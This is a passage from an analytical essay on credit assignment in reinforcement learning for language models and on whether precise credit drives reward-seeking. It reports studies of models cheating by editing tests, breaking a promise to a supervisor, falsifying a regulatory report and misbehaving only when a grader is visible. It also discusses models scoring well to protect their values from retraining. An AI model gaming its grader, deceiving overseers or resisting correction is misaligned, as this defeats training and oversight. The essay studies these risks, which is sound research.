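Imitation worked much less well at this scale. With 13 adjustable numbers, a model trained to copy example solutions reached 83%. Morris and colleagues argue that a model trained by imitation has to store incidental wording along with the useful steps, because nothing in an example separates the two. But the examples weren't the model's own work, so the source of the text differed as well as the kind of training.

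Tiny adapters can also work outside mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) tested a model with 4 billion weights on programming, general knowledge and database queries as well as mathematics. They first trained an ordinary adapter with rewards, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate the result, with a separate signal for every token. The tiny adapters kept 84 to 97% of the original accuracy. In mathematics, training them directly on outcome rewards gave rewards about 10% lower. A good solution can therefore fit into very few numbers even when training on sparse rewards is less effective at finding it.

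Small adapters don't prove that rewards deliver few bits, though. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on one mark per answer, one score per step or one score per token. If an adapter's size had to match the information in the reward, the denser rewards should have required larger adapters. But rank 1 did about as well as training all the weights in every case:

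| Reward | Accuracy with rank 1 | Accuracy with all weights |
|---|---|---|
| One mark per answer | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| One score per step (at its peak) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| One score per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Each run used only 1,600 attempts, which may have been too few to use the full capacity of even the smallest adapter. A single score for the whole attempt also gave the best accuracy. When each step was scored, the model learned to write more and more steps until it stopped giving answers, and accuracy fell to zero.

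Adding adjustable weights can hurt performance. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that performance under GRPO was steady at low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones, even with larger batches. The number of adjustable weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from rewards.

When 13 numbers control the whole network in these experiments, each one moves many of the original weights together, so the learner can't credit those weights separately. This kind of improvement evidently doesn't require structural credit to be divided finely among billions of weights, as evolution strategies also suggested.

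### Which tokens change

The size of an adapter doesn't show which tokens deserved credit. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) took text written by a base model and checked, at each position, whether a version trained with rewards preferred a different token. In four pairs of models, the preference differed at only 1 to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and the base model was much less certain than elsewhere.

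When Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at every position where the two disagreed, accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. This was guaranteed, because both models always picked their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's answer. A more informative test used the trained model's choices only where the base model was uncertain. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one of the four model pairs, came close for another and raised accuracy considerably for the other two.

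Uniform credit can therefore lead to only a few visible changes, as expected if undeserved credit cancels. But this pattern doesn't show that the credit reached the right tokens, because a small change in probabilities can alter a model's first choice only where two tokens were already almost equally likely, whether or not that choice affects the answer. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that most of the changes in probability were in the right direction.

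### Why a few bits go so far

One reply to Ord and Karpathy is that some bits are much more useful than others. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict every detail of a text, and most details are irrelevant to any particular task. A mark carries at most one bit, but that bit is about success at the task. Pretraining has also already supplied the skills, so the rewards only have to make the model use the right ones more often. This would explain why language models can improve within tens to thousands of steps, whereas older systems that learned video games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play.

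Gernitis's runs fit this explanation. Training for 100 steps, with 16 attempts per step and one mark per attempt, raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 52%. The 1,600 marks contained at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, of information.

Akgül and colleagues also needed very few graded attempts. They collected 3,000 attempts at 150 problems and kept the 1,000 attempts at 50 problems that the model solved only some of the time. They adjusted the model's choices only at positions where it was uncertain. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 58.6% to 70.6%, while two versions trained with full reinforcement learning scored 65.6% and 73.2%. The method multiplies each chosen token's log-probability by the attempt's advantage, as REINFORCE does, although Akgül and colleagues present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

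A smaller model improved from 29.8% to 39.8% when it learned only by imitating its right answers, and to 50.2% when it also learned to avoid choices that had led to wrong ones. Imitation provides a signal at every token, but it leaves out the information in failed attempts.

A model that almost never succeeds gets almost no information from rewards, so developers first train it on text that resembles the task until it has a reasonable chance. Learning a language from rewards alone would be far too slow, at 0.0002 bits per guess. Rewards can teach new strategies if there are enough of them. Patel gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Evenly matched games keep the success rate near 50%, where each result is most informative.

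The single bit of information in a pass/fail reward also reflects only what the scorer measures. If a program can pass a software test by cheating, the reward reinforces cheating just as efficiently as it would reinforce good work.

### Averaging over many attempts

A reward that measures the right thing can still be a poor guide to the value of any one action. Suppose a model checks its work in half of its attempts, and succeeds in 52% of the attempts with a check and 48% of those without. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the expected reward is 0.5. The true advantage of checking is only +0.02, but each reward is 0.5 above or below the expected value. After a single attempt, the credit for checking or not checking has the right sign only 52% of the time.

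The typical error of an average over n attempts is 0.5/√n. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts per step, 16 at each of 32 questions, and continued for 10,400 steps. With batches of that size, the estimate would improve as follows:

| Attempts | Typical error | Error compared with the true advantage | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 times as large | 52% |
| 512 (one step) | 0.022 | About equal | About 80% |
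| 10,240 (20 steps) | 0.005 | A quarter | Over 99.99% |
| 5.3 million (whole run) | 0.0002 | About a hundredth | Practically 100% |

In practice, the software changes the weights slightly after every batch instead of computing one average at the end. If these changes are small enough, their errors largely cancel. The model's behaviour shifts during training, so early marks measure how useful checking was to an earlier version of the model.

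Averaging works here because checking helps with many questions. If a trick helps with only one question, the other 31 in the batch provide no evidence about it. The typical error over 16 attempts is 0.125, so the trick would need an advantage of about 0.25 to stand out clearly. Coarse credit therefore works well for learning habits that help a little on almost every question, but poorly for learning details that matter on only one.

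The averages are much worse when success is rare. If the model solves each question 1% of the time, a batch of 512 contains about five right answers, and about 27 of the 32 questions have none. The model learns nothing from those 27 under GRPO. Long attempts also need larger batches, because each one adds more noise from irrelevant tokens.

### Precision per reward and precision in total

Whether brains assign credit more precisely than networks depends partly on whether we compare learning from one reward or from all of them. Animals can learn quickly from a few rewards. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, mice began to favour one of about 34 kinds of action after 10 to 15 bursts of dopamine. Picking out one of 34 equally common actions takes about five bits, so the mice learned a fair amount from each burst. But a burst followed every instance of that action, and a network trained with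 a policy gradient would also learn such a strong effect quickly.

People can learn more from a single outcome by thinking about it. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur, who learns very little from the one bit of whether the company succeeded and a great deal from everything that happened along the way. Karpathy argues that people use reinforcement learning mostly for simple motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. If he is right, we can learn little about how people learn to solve problems by comparing GRPO with dopamine. But this is his opinion, and he cites no experiment in the interview to support it.

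Usable totals exist only for the networks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received 5.3 million marks, but nobody has counted the reward signals in a person's life or measured how many bits each one delivers to a synapse. One signal per waking minute would come to about 7 million over 20 years, close to the model's total, while one per waking second would come to about 420 million. A dopamine signal can also vary in size, so it might carry more than one bit, and many synapses receive it at once.

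More signals would reduce the noise but not a bias like the one in Lorell's example of the drug and the friend. GRPO also has biases, such as the one caused by dividing by the standard deviation.

The argument about reward-seeking concerns the goals a learner has after training, so the combined effect of all its rewards matters more than the effect of any single one. A single noisy reward gives a language model much coarser feedback than a person gets from reflecting on a mistake. But over millions of rewards, training can detect that a common habit raises the success rate by a fraction of a percentage point. Nobody has shown whether a person's dopamine system could do the same over a lifetime.

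## Whether more precise credit would make an agent pursue reward

Suppose a language model learns to repair software and earns a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of tests. Its goal might be to make the program work or to make the tests pass. If the tests are sound, both goals lead to the same code and the same reward. Even perfect credit assignment, which could identify the line that fixed the bug, couldn't favour one goal over the other, because either would have produced that line.

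In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner makes a related point about an agent that puts trash away in a blue room. The agent might learn to do this because it leads to reward, or just as well because it leads to the wall being blue, and Turner asks why anyone would single out the thought about reward. One reason is that trainers can move the agent to a green room, where success still brings reward but no longer comes with a blue wall.

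When two motives produce identical behaviour, the network's starting point helps determine which one grows. In the behavioural selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that training selects, and training also has implicit priors that make some patterns more likely than others from the start. A network trained on a lot of text about working software and very little about graders would probably start with a stronger tendency to care about the software than about the grader.

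### One faulty test in a hundred

Suppose one task in 100 has a faulty test that expects the wrong output. On that task, a model whose goal is working software writes a correct program and gets a reward of 0, while a model whose goal is to pass the test writes what the test expects and gets 1. Both models earn the same reward on the other 99 tasks, so their average rewards differ by 0.01.

If the model solves about half of its tasks, individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. After 2,500 episodes, the typical error of their average is 0.5/√2,500 = 0.01, which is as large as the gap, so the gap is only starting to become detectable.

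More precise credit would remove some of the noise that has nothing to do with the faulty test:

| Standard deviation of the credit | Episodes until the error equals a gap of 0.01 | Rarest fault whose gap equals the error after 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10,000 | 1 task in 50 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 1 task in 100 |
| 0.25 | 625 | 1 task in 200 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 task in 500 |

Less noise therefore lets rarer differences affect training. But the model meets a faulty test only about once in 100 tasks, so perfect credit could reduce the 2,500 episodes only to about 100. If no task has a faulty test, there is no difference to reinforce, however precise the credit is.

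Training for four times as many episodes reduces the error as much as halving the noise. Over DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, the error would shrink to the size of the average effect of a fault in one task in 4,600. A network trained for that long would not need precise credit to learn from faults in 1% of its tasks. Precision would matter more in a short run or for much rarer faults.

### Why reward-seeking might score higher

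The faulty test is a small example of Christiano's argument that gradient descent should favour a policy that aims at reward. In every situation, such a policy scores at least as well as one that aims at the task, and it scores better wherever the reward is flawed.

This assumes that the model can work out what the grader rewards and that doing so has no drawback. *Physics of RL*, an essay that models mathematically how reward-seeking emerges, states similar conditions. The model must be intelligent enough, the reward must be possible to infer, and there must be no penalty for the extra reasoning.

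Real models don't always meet these conditions. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise that it is in an alignment evaluation, where the intended behaviour is to refuse a dangerous instruction, but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards following instructions. A model that didn't want to cause harm would have refused and scored higher. In the software example, suppose reward-seeking gains 1 point in 1% of tasks, where the test is faulty, but loses 1 point in another 2%, where the model misjudges a sound test. The average gap is then −0.01, and more precise credit would help to train reward-seeking out. A model would probably make fewer such mistakes as training went on, so reward-seeking could later become the higher-scoring behaviour.

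A higher score for reward-seeking wouldn't identify the agent's motive either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the classic reward-seeker's motive, wanting a high reward in the current episode, is only one of several that training could favour, and that some of the others are at least as plausible. Faulty tests can show whether an agent wants to pass or wants working software, but not whether it wants passing itself or something that passing leads to.

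### Actions the agent never tries

Turner gives two answers to the selection argument beyond the comparison with evolution. One is that real agents explore very little. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably find the policy that earns the most reward, but only under conditions that include trying everything. In value iteration, for example, the algorithm keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly updates each situation's value from those it can lead to. If a drug on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value eventually spreads back to the agent's current situation, and the agent sets off to get it. A real agent would soon die if it tried every action once, so it may never try the ones that would teach it to seek reward.

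*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point from actions to motives, since the reward can evaluate only the motives that arise during the model's exploration. More precise credit can't remove this limit. Exact gradients can strengthen a dormant tendency, as they did with unit D, but only if it favours an action the model took.

Christiano replied that limited exploration would teach an agent to want task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. I think his argument is the better one for current language models, because a coding model can find a flawed reward without exploring far.

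 It meets them in the course of ordinary training.

How often the model thinks about the grader at the start of training still matters. If it did so in one attempt in a million, a run of 5.3 million attempts would include only about five examples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how a behaviour spreads in training from two measurements made beforehand: how common the behaviour is, and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. For the faulty tests, that advantage would be 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 standard deviations.

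The report uses a type of equation from population genetics. In the standard version, the logarithm of a behaviour's odds rises at a steady rate proportional to its advantage. Going from one attempt in a million to one in two therefore takes only three times as long as going from one in 100 to one in two. Plain policy gradients reinforce rare behaviours more slowly. When a single weight controls the choice between two behaviours, the gradient is also proportional to the rarer one's probability, so the log-odds of a behaviour that starts at one in a million initially rise about 10,000 times more slowly than those of one that starts at 1%.

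The report's predictions of reward gains, made with a learning constant fitted to one run, correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Its equation also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. This is good evidence that starting frequency and reward advantage matter, but the report measured behaviour, not the motives behind it.

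### Agents that protect their values

Turner also argues that agents will protect the values they already have, like the trash-collecting AI that leaves its reward button alone. Byrnes pointed out that whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Suppose someone wants people to eat lots of raspberries. If their preferences change during their life, they should avoid highly addictive drugs, which could make them stop caring about raspberries. But if they have a genetic taste for raspberries and are thinking about evolution, they should have as many descendants as possible, who will inherit the taste.

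A language model in training may be closer to the evolutionary case. If it understands that training will alter whatever produces low scores, it can protect its present values by scoring well. Turner's second answer could then lead to reward-seeking as a means of self-protection. Turner's essay also quotes Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to prevent unwelcome changes to its values. Pope classes this as seeking power, not reward.

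More precise credit wouldn't distinguish a model that pursues reward to protect its values from one that wants reward for its own sake, because both take the same actions. It might not even weaken the protected values, since those values led the model to the rewarded actions.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model tries to satisfy its grader, researchers need a situation where the grader rewards something different from what somebody else wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such situations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. Their study, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four checkpoints (saved stages) of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained capabilities with reinforcement learning and included no safety training.

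The researchers trained one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

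Both halves of the belief were necessary because, in early experiments, models that learned only what one authority wanted tended to infer that the others wanted it too. Such a model might have followed the grader's preference in order to please users. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model had no described behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and choose whatever it thought the evaluators hoped to see.

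The study compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Each checkpoint needed 36 trained copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three matters of coding style and two directions of belief. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. Choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the shift toward the grader wasn't just a result of later models absorbing documents better. The shift was clear on two of the study's four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

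Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the opposite. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
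|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of the effect came from the model becoming honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that the late checkpoint acted on beliefs about its grader. It doesn't show whether the model valued approval for its own sake or as a means to another end, since Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. It also doesn't show that precise credit caused the reward-seeking. The later checkpoints had received more training and were presumably more capable, and the researchers didn't vary the method of credit assignment. If that method stayed the same throughout the run, reward-seeking increased without the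 updates becoming more precise.

The result also comes from a single run, and an attempt to repeat it on another model failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency, or the method may have been poorly set up. Højmark and colleagues warn that a poor set-up could cause a null result on a new model, and they had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably.

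### Training on rewards that a model can cheat

If the argument from faulty tests is right, flawed rewards should increase reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks in which the model could pass by editing the tests. They varied which of two ways of building a list the grader supposedly preferred, and measured how much this changed the model's code. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

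The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them. But Højmark and colleagues compared the cheating models with the original ones, not with models trained for just as long on tests that couldn't be edited. The extra reinforcement learning might therefore account for some of the increase.

Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", cheated on many kinds of graded task but behaved no worse than the ordinary version when there was no grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, and would do such things only when a prompt said its work would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

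The model misbehaved when a grader was visible but not in ungraded conversations. This fits reward-seeking better than the flawed rewards simply having made the model worse, which should have caused misbehaviour in both settings. The model could also have learned habits that graded tasks trigger, without wanting reward, and this explanation predicts much the same behaviour in these tests as reward-seeking does.

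### Why variety might matter more

*Physics of RL* uses equations to explore why varied training might favour reward-seeking over habits that work in only one environment. In each attempt, the model either reasons about reward or doesn't. The model gets better at whichever approach it practises, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments.

Suppose training in one environment strengthens reward-seeking and a local habit by one unit each. Suppose also that a fifth of the gain in reward-seeking carries over to each other environment, but only a fiftieth of the gain in the habit does. The two gains are equal with one environment, but with 50, reward-seeking gains 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 units in each environment, while the habit gains 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98.

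In the essay's simulations, enough variety in environments can therefore make reward-seeking dominant even when it is rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more environments this takes. This happens if reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the alternatives, but neither condition is certain. A reader of the essay objected that reasoning about the grader takes effort, and that a model that must learn each task's skills anyway might do better to put its effort there. Others noted that general skills unrelated to reward, such as arithmetic, also carry over to many environments.

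Van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their method, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Holding computing fixed separates the effect of variety from that of the amount of training, which the o3 checkpoints can't do. Even if the prediction is right, it would not show that more precise credit has the same effect as more variety.

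### Whether coarse credit could be the cause

Coarse credit might itself encourage reward-seeking. According to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*, training reinforces a successful route "along its whole length". This includes any thought such as "the grader will probably check this".

But GRPO also weakens the same thought in every failed attempt. If thinking about the grader makes no difference to the model's success rate, the credit cancels on average, as it did for "so" and "thus". Noise could still make the thought more or less common. In the standard genetic model of such drift, a trait that starts in 1% of a population has a 1% chance of taking over, so chance doesn't favour thoughts about reward over any others.

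The result is different if the model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 50% of the others. A simple form of training keeps the successful attempts and teaches the model to produce more like them. One round of this raises the share of attempts with thoughts about the grader from 10% to 11.8%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches about half after 12 rounds.

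Even with exact credit, training could make thoughts about the grader more common when those thoughts don't cause success. Perhaps the model sometimes decides to work carefully, and careful attempts succeed more often and are more likely to mention the grader. Exact credit would go to the decision to be careful and not to the mention, but the model would then work carefully more often and so mention the grader more often.

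*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small simulation. Each possible action has a quality, which determines its reward, and a trait, which doesn't. Training with GRPO increased the trait when it was more common among good actions and reduced it when it was more common among bad ones. Training could not increase or reduce a trait that no available action displayed. The simulation shows that traits can spread without affecting reward, but it doesn't show that coarse credit causes them to spread. Quality and trait belong to the same action, so even a perfect learner couldn't choose one without the other.

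More generally, unbiased coarse credit gives the same average update as exact credit, so it can consistently favour reward-seeking only where exact credit would too. However, finer credit that is biased could increase reward-seeking if it comes from a learned scorer that the model can exploit, for example by writing safe but useless steps.

Credit that fades over time may also favour shortcuts. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes small agents whose reward came from keeping simulated needs satisfied. When the researchers gave them an easy action that reset those needs, the agents learned to use it and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned more of the same reward. This is possibly because resetting brought reward immediately, while solving the task took longer and was harder to credit. If so, more precise temporal credit would have helped the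 agents avoid the shortcut. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the agents may instead have stopped exploring too early.

Evidence from large models suggests that thoughts about the grader often help raise reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has internal representations of its grader, and that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the grader representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Suppressing part of a network can do other damage, but the fall suggests that the representation helped the model score well. If so, exact credit would also have strengthened it.

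Researchers could test the effect of precision directly by training copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of attempts and changing only the credit. One copy could receive GRPO's uniform credit, another could receive the same credit with added noise, and a third could receive credit estimated from fresh continuations, as in VinePPO. The researchers would also need to compare the copies at equal skill, since better credit speeds up ordinary learning too. If the argument from identical behaviour is right, precision should make little difference to reward-seeking when every test used to grade the tasks is sound. When a few of those tests are faulty, the copy with the most precise credit should learn to exploit them first.
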